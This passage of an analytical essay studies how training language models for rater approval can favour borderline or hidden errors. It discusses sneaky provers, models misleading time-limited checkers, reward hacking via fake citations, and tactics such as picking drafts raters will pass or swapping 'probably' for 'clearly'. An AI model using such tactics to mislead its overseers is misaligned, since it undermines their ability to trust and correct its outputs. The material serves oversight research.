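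A prover that could predict raters' reactions would not have to wait for training to select for borderline steps. Suppose it drafts ten arguments for the same false conclusion and submits the one it expects raters to like best. If each draft has a 10 percent chance of resting on a borderline step instead of a plain error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the prover always recognises such a draft, raters will approve about 41 percent of what it submits, compared with 10.5 percent for a prover that submits its first draft. It could also adapt its drafts to a particular rater who is lenient about what people mean by "everything".

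Even this prover need not intend to deceive anyone, because it could rank drafts by expected approval without representing whether the conclusion is true. Deception in the usual sense would also require it to recognise that the thief had no key and still argue that the thief had one.

### Must there be a bad step?

A tree with true leaves and a false root, like the hall argument, must contain a bad step, but it may not contain one that a rater should have rejected. If a kind of step is 95 percent reliable, its conclusion will be false one time in 20, and the step then counts as bad. A rater who accepted it because it was very likely to hold still made no mistake by the looser standard of "follows". Such failures become more likely as arguments get longer. Selection can still favour these steps, but a rater cannot catch the failure by reading more carefully.

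### Errors that hurried raters miss

Careful raters accept borderline steps more often than plain errors almost by definition, since a plain error is one that nearly all of them reject. But the raters who supply the reward may not be careful. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering test, people had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Even before the model was trained for approval, they accepted more than 40 percent of its wrong answers. They were judging whole arguments, not single steps, and many of the errors may have been subtle. Still, a 5 percent acceptance rate for plain errors looks optimistic for people in a hurry.

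If raters accepted 30 percent of plain errors, each round would multiply the ratio of borderline to plain errors by 2 rather than 12. After two rounds, only 31 percent of the surviving errors would be borderline, and they would not become the majority until the fourth round. Errors therefore concentrate more strongly in borderline steps when raters catch more of the plain errors.

Errors can also go unnoticed in calculations and unit conversions, which caused many of the disputes over logic in Jacovi and colleagues' data. More time or better tools would expose many of these errors, but calculation cannot settle whether "everything" includes the door.

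Very long training could also move errors out of borderline steps altogether. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 wrong arguments rest on a bad step that 95 percent of raters accept, such as a small unsupported detail far from the main point of a sentence. Each round removes only 5 percent of these arguments but 40 percent of the borderline ones, so by the seventh round they outnumber the borderline ones. The case that training favours borderline steps is therefore strongest when training stops fairly early, or when bad steps that nearly everyone accepts are too rare for the prover to find.

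### Putting the error in a premise

All 1,000 arguments in the example start from true premises, but a prover could instead state a falsehood as fact, such as that Priya told the caretaker she had locked the door. Every later step would then be easy to accept, and a rater who judged only the steps would find nothing wrong.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong arguments use an invented fact like this, 100 use a bad borderline step and 800 contain a plain error. If raters can't see the notes and accept 80 percent of the arguments with an invented fact, those make up 44 percent of the surviving wrong arguments after one round and 63 percent after two. Borderline arguments make up only about a third after each round. If raters can look up the facts and accept just 5 percent of the arguments with an invented fact, the borderline share after one round is back to 57 percent. Better fact-checking could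 thus make bad borderline steps the main kind of error that survives.

Wen and colleagues saw both kinds of error in models trained for approval. Some answers relied on invented evidence, and others contained subtle causal errors. Models also selected evidence that supported a wrong answer. If each quotation is accurate, a fact-checker will find nothing false, but the quotations may no longer support the conclusion once someone reads what the model left out. A rater who sees only the quotations and the conclusion may be unable to detect the problem.

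### What changes when the reward depends on correct answers

People rarely score every argument during training. According to Wen and colleagues, developers usually train a *reward model* to imitate human ratings, and the prover then learns from its scores. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. A reward model can reproduce the raters' weaknesses and even magnify them. If raters accept a step 60 percent of the time, a model that outputs the more likely verdict would pass it every time.

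If the developers know the right answers, they can reward correct answers instead of approved ones. In the simplest case, an answer depends on a single step with acceptance rate *a* and reliability *r*. Rewarding approval then gives the step an average reward of *a*, and rewarding correctness gives it *r*. If the reward requires both, the average is *ar*.

Imagine the committee's notes also record that nobody set the burglar alarm on Friday, and that volunteers nearly always set it when they lock up. A prover could infer that nobody locked the door. Suppose this step is 95 percent reliable, but only 60 percent of raters accept it because the others don't trust the volunteers' habits. The inference from Priya's remark has the same figures as before, 70 percent acceptance and 50 percent reliability.

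| Step | Reward for approval | Reward for correctness | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's remark, so she locked up | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| No alarm set, so nobody locked up | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Training on approval alone favours the remark, which leads to the wrong answer about the thief. The other two rewards favour the alarm.

Kirchner and colleagues impose a stricter condition on a prover in the helpful role. Every correct solution must receive a higher reward than every incorrect one, however convincing, and the verifier's score only ranks the correct solutions among themselves. But the prover is still rewarded when a bad step happens to lead to the right answer, which can happen often on a yes-or-no question like the one about the key.

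Rewarding correctness alone also has a drawback. Kirchner and colleagues found that it gave high accuracy on school maths problems, but the solutions were very unlike those people write and were hard for people with limited time to judge. Adding the verifier's approval to the reward kept the solutions easier to check, but the prover solved fewer problems than one trained on correctness alone. They call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Developers who want arguments that people can check therefore have a reason to keep approval in the reward even when they know the answers.

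That protection is missing when nobody knows the answers. Developers could train a prover on questions with known answers and hope that its good habits carry over to other questions, but Kirchner and colleagues leave training with few or no known answers to future work. Training on school maths would also teach a prover little caution about remarks like Priya's, because the problems seldom depend on what someone meant by "everything". Disputes that were later settled might make better training material, if there are enough of them and they resemble the new cases.

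### How well models predict disagreement

Selection only requires that the prover sometimes produce bad borderline steps. This is a modest assumption, because models learn from human writing, which is full of inferences that readers dispute. The better a prover can predict raters' judgments, the more quickly and precisely it could find the steps they will pass. It would not need to predict exact approval percentages, because choosing the best of ten drafts only requires ranking them roughly correctly.

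In 2020, models were poor at predicting how human raters would divide. On the disputed MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, none of the models that Nie and colleagues tested came closer to the raters' votes than an equal split among the three answers. Those models had learned to pick a single label, and they are several generations old.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked newer models what share of annotators would give a certain label in tasks on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement across items. It never exceeded about 0.46 when the models stated a percentage outright, which worked better than sampling many answers.

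They also compared reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models gave the better forecast in only 18 percent of comparisons. The researchers then read 40 cases where the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85 percent of these, the reasoning model focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way. Asking the chat models to think step by step usually improved their forecasts, so reasoning as such was not the problem. If this pattern holds for inference steps, rewarding verifiable answers could make a prover worse at predicting raters' judgments as well as less inclined to mislead them. But the tasks were quite different from judging arguments, and the reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 series, date from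 2025.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tests much newer models. Each of the 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, giving one label per item. The paper compares the models' votes with those of the 100 human raters and expresses the result as the number of randomly chosen people who would do equally well.

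Suppose 70 percent of people accept a step and 30 percent reject it. If we estimate those shares from one random person's verdict, the squared error, summed over the two answers, averages 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. With *m* people, it averages 0.42/*m*. Averaging this error over all the items shows how many people would match the models' error. The 32 models together matched the accuracy of 2.3 people on the MNLI items, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on the short stories. Adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures to only about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

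However, each model was asked for its own verdict, not for a prediction of how people would vote. Someone who is sure that "everything" includes the door may still know that others will object. The result shows that pooling models' opinions is a poor way to estimate how people will divide, but a model could do better if it were asked to predict the division or rewarded for predicting it well.

Training on human labels does bring a model's predictions closer to human votes. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) left a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged and trained an add-on that adjusts its internal activations at one layer, using about 18,000 sentence pairs with five human labels each. On the 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs, none of which they used in training, the average distance between the model's predictions and the votes of 100 raters fell from 0.371 to 0.198, where 0 is a perfect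 match. Two separate groups of 100 people in Nie and colleagues' data were only 0.06 to 0.07 apart. The two papers may scale the distance slightly differently, but not by enough to explain that difference.

The add-on needed labels from the task it was used on, and preliminary tests showed limited transfer between tasks. That restriction would matter less for a prover in training, because the raters it has to convince score its own arguments for approval.

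*EVADE* (2025) is closer to what a prover does, since it has language models write explanations for labels and then score how well those explanations hold up. Discarding the weak explanations brought the mix of labels closer to the human votes in ChaosNLI, especially for the larger models, but setting the threshold too high made the match worse again. The models' scores therefore partly reflect what people find plausible. None of these experiments tested whether a leading model can predict how raters would split on the steps of its own arguments, so a prover's ability to target steps that divide raters remains largely unmeasured.

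### Borderline steps in honest arguments

A borderline step is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. A committee working out what happened on Friday night has to rely on remarks, habits and guesses about what people meant, and even the correct argument from the unset alarm contains a borderline step.

Suppose raters have approved 100 arguments, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Training has pushed the errors into borderline steps, so 19 of the 20 wrong arguments rest on one. But 48 of the 80 right arguments also rely on a borderline step, because the subject requires such steps. The probability that an approved argument is wrong therefore rises from 20 percent to 19/67, or about 28 percent, if it has a borderline step, and falls to 1/33, or about 3 percent, if it has none. Under these assumptions, a borderline step is only weak evidence of an error, though its absence is good evidence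 that the argument is right.

Counting borderline steps in a trained prover's output would not settle whether training had favoured them, because on the same figures many right arguments contain them too. Researchers would have to compare right and wrong arguments on similar questions, before and after training. The committee also could not protect itself by refusing every argument with a borderline step, since that would reject 48 of the 80 right arguments along with 19 of the 20 wrong ones.

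## How acceptable steps can add up to a false conclusion

The hall argument fails at step 2, which a strict enough rater could have rejected. Other arguments reach a false conclusion even though every step looks acceptable when a careful rater reads it on its own. This can happen because small doubts about many steps add up, or because a word changes meaning between steps.

### Small doubts add up

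The *uncertainty* of a statement, written *u*, is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much uncertainty a valid argument can pass on from its premises to its conclusion. If premises A₁, …, Aₙ strictly entail C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) explains the result with a matchbox and two broken matches. The matches are 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as the box, and they represent premises with those probabilities. If both are laid lengthwise in the box, they must overlap along at least 0.7 of it, because their lengths total 1.7. The overlap represents the cases where both premises are true. The conclusion is true in all of those cases, so its uncertainty is at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. Adding further premises one at a time gives the general rule.

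Adams's rule applies only when the premises strictly entail the conclusion. In another of Edgington's examples, someone is 90 percent sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80 percent sure that John will beat Sue. Nothing follows about Mary's chances against Sue, because Mary could lose to Sue even if both predictions come true. Many steps in ordinary arguments have a gap of this kind. We can still apply the rule to them if we add a premise for each doubtful step, of the form "if the step's premises are true, so is its conclusion". The argument is then strictly valid, and any doubt about the step becomes doubt about the added premise.

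Suppose an argument has ten such steps, each with a probability of 0.95, and no other doubtful premises. The uncertainties add up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the conclusion's probability is guaranteed only to be at least 0.5. If the steps fail independently, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Both figures are minimums because the conclusion could still be true even if a step fails.

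The lower figure applies when no two steps ever fail together, so each one fails in a different 5 percent of cases. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that this worst case is always logically possible if the argument needs every premise. With 20 steps at 0.95, the guaranteed minimum probability of the conclusion is zero.

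Adams and Levine add that the limit can be a product instead of a sum when the probability of a conditional means the probability of its conclusion given its premises. A step's reliability is such a probability. Suppose each step's premises are the previous conclusion and known facts, and its conclusion is true in 95 percent of the cases where those premises are true. After ten steps, the final conclusion is true in at least about 60 percent of cases, whether or not the failures are independent. The worst case above does not meet the condition that every step be 95 percent reliable. Out of 100 cases, the tenth step's premises are true in only 55, and the step fails in 5 of those, so its reliability is about 91 percent.

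A rater can therefore be right to accept each of ten steps as very likely, even though the argument as a whole is only slightly better than a coin toss. In a single chain of steps, the conclusion depends on every step. An argument is less fragile when its conclusion doesn't need every premise to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, so Adams's rule doesn't guarantee it any probability above zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. On average about 6.3 are wrong, so the chance of 30 or more errors is at most 6.3/30, or 21 percent, even if errors tend to occur together.

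A rule that accepts an argument whenever each step clears a threshold ignores how doubt accumulates across steps. In one analysis of its film-review experiment, Ought accepted a tree if a low-end estimate for every step was above 50 percent. Four steps at 60 percent each would pass, although the chance that all four hold is only 13 percent if they are independent. Under this rule, 9 of the 25 trees for false claims passed. But Ought mainly blamed faults within steps, such as missing evidence that participants overlooked, and did not list accumulated doubt as a cause. The trees had only about four steps on average, so accumulated doubt might matter more in longer arguments.

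### Moves too small to refuse

Suppose the theatre group's insurance covers thefts that members report "promptly", and the committee reported the stolen projector after three weeks. A prover could argue that a report after one hour is prompt, that if a report after one hour is prompt then so is one after two hours, and so on up to 504 hours, or three weeks. Each step adds only one hour, which hardly seems enough to turn a prompt report into a late one.

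This is a form of the *sorites paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. In his version, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. Philosophers call a word *tolerant* if such small differences never affect whether it applies.

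A rater who accepts one of these steps because an hour makes no difference has the same reason to accept every later one. The argument also works in reverse. A report sent after six months is not prompt, and sending it an hour earlier would not make it prompt. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that no report is ever prompt. A prover could therefore use the rater's tolerance for one-hour differences to support either answer to the committee's question.

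According to *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff, 1997), it is commonly agreed that we should not accept the principle of tolerance, but giving it up does not by itself solve the paradox. A rater who gives it up still does not know which step to reject.

Edgington's reply fits Adams's rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, her theory gives statements degrees of truth but keeps classical logic, so the argument is valid and the fault must lie in its premises. Each conditional can fall slightly short of clear truth. If the shortfalls add up as uncertainties do, they must total at least 1, because the argument runs from a clearly true premise to a clearly false conclusion. Cutting an argument into smaller steps can make this weakness harder to see. Over 503 steps, the average shortfall need only be about 0.2 percent, which no rater would notice. If the prover instead covered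 the three weeks in ten steps of about two days each, the average would be at least 10 percent, and some raters would probably object.

### A word that changes its meaning

In practice, people stop before the end of such a series. *Notes to Sorites Paradox* (Raffman and Hyde, 2025) describes how this can happen when speakers judge neighbouring ages in pairs. They may call someone aged exactly 65 "old" when comparing them with someone a day older, but "middle-aged" when comparing them with someone a day younger. The two ages in each pair get the same label, but the label for 65 differs between the pairs. An ambiguous word can hide a larger shift in meaning from one step to the next.

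Suppose the committee asks whether Dan may vote at tonight's annual meeting, and the prover argues that he may:

1. Dan painted the scenery for the spring play, and the programme lists the scene painters as part of the company. So Dan was part of the company.
2. Dan was part of the company that put on the spring play. So Dan was a member of the group in the spring.
3. Dan was a member in the spring, and nobody left over the summer. So Dan was still a member in September.
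4. Dan was still a member in September, and nobody has left since. So Dan is a member now.
5. Dan is a member now, and the rules say that every member has a vote. So Dan may vote.

Dan has never paid a subscription, and in the rules "member" means someone who has. He may not vote.

| Step | If "member" means someone who takes part | If "member" means someone who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows | Follows |
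| 2 | Follows | Does not follow |
| 3 | Follows | Follows |
| 4 | Follows | Follows |
| 5 | Does not follow | Follows |

Every step follows on at least one reading of the word, but no single reading makes all five follow. A rater who sees only step 2 will probably think of taking part, because the step is about a play. A rater who sees only step 5 will probably think of subscriptions, because the step mentions the rules. Both raters read the word sensibly and accept their steps.

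If all the raters read the steps this way, each step has an acceptance rate of 100 percent. A sound argument would get the same votes, so no method of combining votes could distinguish the two, even one that required unanimity. A cautious rater could point out that "member" is ambiguous, but without seeing step 5, she couldn't know that the ambiguity mattered. Most ordinary words are ambiguous, so rejecting every step that contains an ambiguous word would also block many sound arguments.

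In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis calls a reading of an argument *unmixed* if each ambiguous expression keeps one meaning throughout. If a classically valid argument's premises are all true on one unmixed reading, its conclusion is true on that reading too. When separate raters judge the steps, they can establish only that each step is acceptable on some reading, and that reading may differ from step to step.

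Lewis also gives an example of one person holding inconsistent beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different combinations of these beliefs in different situations, but never all three at once. Similarly, when each rater sees only one step of an argument, nobody considers the whole argument.

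### Judging the whole chain

One remedy is to have a single rater read the entire argument. Someone who reads all five steps about Dan can notice that "member" changes meaning, but may still miss it if they consider only one step at a time. However, the rater has to keep the whole argument in mind, and people started checking steps separately partly because long arguments are hard to follow.

Reading a whole chain of reasoning can also make later mistakes harder to see. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), language models checked such chains for errors. One chain used a nonexistent rule to derive a symbol, SG, and then used a real rule to derive C6 from SG. A model that judged the whole chain rejected the first step but accepted the second, although nothing had established SG.

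Their method, ARES, instead accounts for doubt about earlier claims when it scores later ones. It goes through the chain many times. At each new claim, a language model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the earlier claims ARES has kept, and ARES keeps the new claim with that probability. The claim's score is the average of these estimates over all the runs. If each of ten claims follows from the previous one with probability 0.95, and has no support without it, the tenth scores about 0.60, the same as the product above.

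On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89 percent on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms, while other methods fell to between 30 and 40 percent. On PRMBench, an existing collection of reasoning with errors, a model judging the whole chain did about as well as ARES. These experiments used small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B, and today's stronger models might be harder to mislead.

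ARES needs more computation than a single reading. For a ten-step chain, keeping the sampling error within 0.1 takes 265 runs in theory, though 17 worked nearly as well in tests by You and colleagues. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the underlying model rates steps like the one from Priya's remark too highly, the scores will be too high as well. ARES might catch a shift like the one in "member", since the model judges each claim alongside earlier ones. But You and colleagues created the errors in their artificial chains by removing rules, so the results on those chains don't show whether ARES would catch such a shift.

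### Limiting the total doubt

The committee could also accept an argument only if the doubts about its steps add up to no more than, say, 20 percent. If the estimates are right and the known facts are true, Adams's rule then guarantees that the conclusion is at least 80 percent probable. The limit allows four steps at 95 percent or 20 steps at 99 percent. But it rejects every argument with ten steps at 95 percent, including those with true conclusions, and it encourages the prover to merge several moves into one step, since raters may underestimate the combined doubt.

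Raters would have to tell 95 percent from 99 percent, but the estimates in Ought's experiment were far less precise. Estimates for the same step varied widely, and most steps averaged above 50 percent, even when they supported claims that the experts had written to be false.

Acceptance rates can't replace such estimates. If we used the earlier rejection rates as measures of doubt, the inference from Priya's remark would have 30 percent doubt and the inference from the unset alarm would have 40 percent. Under a limit of 35 percent, the inference from the remark would pass and the one from the alarm would fail, even though the one from the alarm is far more reliable.

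Developers don't need to ask raters for probabilities if they have enough arguments that people have already checked for correctness. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) split answers to maths problems into claims, had a language model map which claims depend on which, and gave each claim a risk score. They used checked examples to find a cut-off at which the remaining claims form a correct argument at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. For a new answer, the method removes claims above the cut-off and any that depend on them. With the rate set at 90 percent, it kept at least 80 percent of the original claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same kind of guarantee to scientific writing.

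The method may remove the final answer, leaving the committee with a sound argument that doesn't answer its question. The guarantee also assumes that new answers come from the same mix as the checked ones, but training a prover for approval changes that mix. People still have to decide which checked arguments are correct. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because they consider it "both subjective and context-sensitive", so disagreements over borderline steps would affect the cut-off.

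### Fixing definitions at the start

If the prover had to define "member" at the start as someone who has paid this year's subscription, a rater who knew the definition could reject step 2 without seeing step 5. Defining "prompt" as "within 48 hours" would likewise stop the sorites argument at 48 hours. In debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers, cross-examination can similarly make a debater commit to one meaning.

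Definitions take time to write and read, and someone has to guess which words will matter. A prover barred from shifting the meaning of "member" could still say that Dan "belongs to the group". A precise definition can also be arbitrary. If "prompt" is defined as within 48 hours, a report made after 49 hours is late, even if the insurer would have considered it prompt. If the prover writes the definitions, it may choose ones that make its answer true but change the committee's question.

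Lewis considers a pessimist's objection that we can't remove all ambiguity, because the words in any definition are themselves vague or ambiguous. He grants that this may be right, but replies that we rarely need to remove all of it. We only need to remove enough that each statement is either true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. "Someone who has paid this year's subscription" is still vague when a cheque has not cleared, but Dan has paid nothing, so the vagueness does not affect his case. Lewis has no firm view on whether we can always remove enough ambiguity.

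Definitions can settle the meaning of the prover's own words, but not what other people meant by theirs. The committee could define "everything" to include the door, but that would not change what Priya meant when she spoke to the caretaker.

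## What experiments on models trained to convince have found

In 2024, two research groups trained language models to produce convincing answers and asked people to check those answers. Kirchner and colleagues used school maths, and Wen and colleagues used reading comprehension and programming. Neither group collected many judgments of individual steps, so their results test the argument about borderline steps only indirectly.

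### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues trained one model to play two roles. The prover earned rewards for convincing a small verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. They prompted the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw that would change the answer, and warned it against making the flaw obvious. Wen and colleagues' term for this is intended sophistry. The experiment shows how a model misleads a checker when researchers ask it to, which may differ from what happens in ordinary training.

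In each round of training, the researchers first taught a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from all earlier rounds. Then they trained the prover against that verifier. In the main run, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train each. The sneaky prover kept finding wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training to do so in later rounds.

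The reward that worked best in practice broke the rule that a helpful prover should receive more for any correct solution than for any wrong one. The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and any solution that scored below the batch's average received −1. For a solution above the average, the reward was the margin above the average, made negative if the solution didn't suit the prover's role. A helpful prover therefore received −0.3 for a wrong solution 0.3 above the average, but −1 for a correct solution just below the average. Training sometimes favoured a convincing wrong solution over an unconvincing correct one, even though the correct answers were known.

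A reward that put correctness first worked less well, because fooling the verifier did not get steadily harder with each round. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

### Flaws that became local

One wrong solution from the first round has a mistake in almost every line. The problem is about a boy who spends 45 minutes on one exam, twice as long on a second, and three hours on all three. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

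By contrast, a solution from late in the fourth round has only one error, and it is subtle. Two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution calculates 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Not all late solutions were this subtle, and another from the same stage gives November 11 days instead of 30.

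Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by having GPT-4 score small portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. Over the rounds, the average score rose, while the score of the worst portion stayed very low. We would expect this if the flaws were shrinking to a single place. Suppose a solution has ten portions, and GPT-4 gives 0.9 to sound ones and 0.1 to flawed ones. If the number of flawed portions falls from five to one, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.82, but the minimum stays at 0.1.

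This is mixed evidence for the argument about borderline steps. The errors became fewer and more isolated, as we would expect from selection. If they had also become borderline, we might expect GPT-4's worst score to drift towards the middle, but it still indicated a clear flaw. However, a single model's score is a poor guide to how 100 people would divide, so the result doesn't rule out that some of the flaws were borderline.

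School maths also leaves little room for borderline steps. The closest published example is a late solution that translates words into the wrong equation, a step that depends on what a sentence means. One problem in the human trial says that a pink frog weighs 10 pounds less than a yellow snake. If the frog weighs 50 pounds, the snake weighs 60, and a solution that wrote 50 − 10 for the snake would have misread the sentence. A hurried reader might miss this, but careful readers would hardly disagree about it, because the people who write such problems try to give them only one reading.

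### Checking solutions in 45 seconds

In the main human trial, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

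Kirchner and colleagues did not include the sneaky solutions in this trial. They had shown them to people only in an earlier pilot, with ten checkers and a one-minute limit. Accuracy on them fell from round to round, which the researchers list among their findings in the abstract. But they warn in an appendix that the pilot may be flawed. The checkers saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgments. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice is unlikely to, because it normally makes people more accurate.

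The instructions also told people to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. That is sensible for school maths, but it discourages the kind of objection a strict reader would raise to Priya's "everything". A trial on ordinary arguments would need different instructions.

Another of the group's experiments comes closer to training for approval alone. The prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. Against small verifiers, the prover eventually learned to write convincing nonsense, and the researchers ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally made it harder to fool. When people in the pilot judged solutions from this experiment, their accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, so there is no good evidence that they shared the weaknesses the prover found in the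 verifier.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* ran a similar game with smaller open models. Its prover solved 22.3 percent of the test problems, against 57.0 percent for a model trained only to be correct. When a separate model rewrote finished solutions instead, accuracy was 56.9 percent. As in the original experiment, the sneaky model needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The paper reports no human trial, so it doesn't show whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

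Training the rewriting model also depends on known answers. When the original solution was wrong, the reward penalised the model for being unusually convincing. Developers who didn't know the answers could not apply that penalty and could only reward the model for being convincing, which would bring back the original problem.

### Approval rises and correctness does not

Wen and colleagues studied ordinary training, with no sneaky role. For the reading task, they gave Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. They trained two copies with different reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded a different small model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people checking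 programs mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to check each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved | Wrong verdicts overall | Change in overall approval |
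|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. After the models were trained with the first reward, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Approval of wrong answers also rose much more than approval overall, which suggests people became less willing to accept right answers. The two increases aren't fully comparable, though, because the false-approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

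The increase was widespread, with error rates rising for 71 percent of the checkers with the first reading reward, 76 percent with the second, and 90 percent in programming. Checkers also made at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. On the reading task, the models' arguments were often so unconvincing that people said they were unsure. So reinforcement learning does not by itself make a model misleading; the harm came from a reward the models could earn without being right.

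### The limits of a three-minute check

A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which most people need roughly 15 minutes to read. Checkers had three minutes, so they had to skim it and rely on the model's account. A full reading would probably have exposed many of the errors they approved.

The paper's best example of a subtle fallacy seems to be of this kind. The question was how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from full open-access journals, and the right answer is that hybrid journals contain both free and paid-for articles. The trained model argued that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free, that they therefore use "green" open access, and that this is the difference. Checkers credited the argument with "reasonable logic". But anyone who knew the term would reject the second claim as a non sequitur, because green open access normally means that authors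 put a copy in a public repository.

The example is still a chain of acceptable steps with one bad step in the middle, as the selection argument predicts. Before training, the model had argued for the same wrong answer by claiming that hybrid journals mix green and gold access. A checker easily saw that this could not be the difference.

Another difficulty is that the reading benchmark's answer key takes as correct whatever answer a group of three to five people with no time limit settled on. If a question depended on a borderline inference, the key would reflect whichever view had more support in that small group. Such a benchmark can't show whether a disputed inference leads to false conclusions, because readers' judgments define what counts as false.

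Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, did not compare checkers of different ability, and asked checkers only whether an answer was correct. They suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder for a model to exploit. The models are also small by current standards. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers but might defend them better.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the same idea to invented references. A model earns approval if its answer looks sourced, and only a check can reveal whether it is. According to the paper, developers who collect people's preferences usually skip that check because it is expensive. A reader can look up a reference to see whether it exists, but has no comparable way to settle a borderline inference step.

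### What readers miss in flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which kinds of flaw people notice. They took model-written reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable, left some pieces sound and inserted one error into each of the others. The error was a missing premise or step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Eight hundred people each read one piece and said whether it contained an error.

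People reported an error in 69.0 percent of the pieces with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 percent of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5 percent of the sound pieces. If 15.5 percent of readers would report an error in any piece, then only about 28 percent of the other readers noticed an omission, since (39.4 − 15.5)/(100 − 15.5) ≈ 0.28.

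An omission is like a borderline step, such as step 2 of the hall argument, because a reader who fills in the missing premise without noticing will accept the step. Park and colleagues think some people may have considered the missing part too obvious to mention. In such cases, it could be reasonable for them not to report an error.

Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same weakness. They found between 30 and 68 percent of the omissions, a smaller share than of the contradictions. In a separate test, a prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but it also led the checker to report errors in half of the sound pieces.

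People also reported errors less often when the wording was confident, in 40.5 percent of pieces compared with 47.0 percent of those with neutral wording. Their agreement with the conclusion hardly changed. A prover could therefore make people less likely to report a weak step by replacing "probably" with "clearly", without changing the inference.

### How persuasive current models are

Persuasion experiments measure something broader than whether people accept an inference, but they show how much a model can influence people's judgments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a test of false approval. People took a quiz of two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading successfully. For each question, the researchers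 randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

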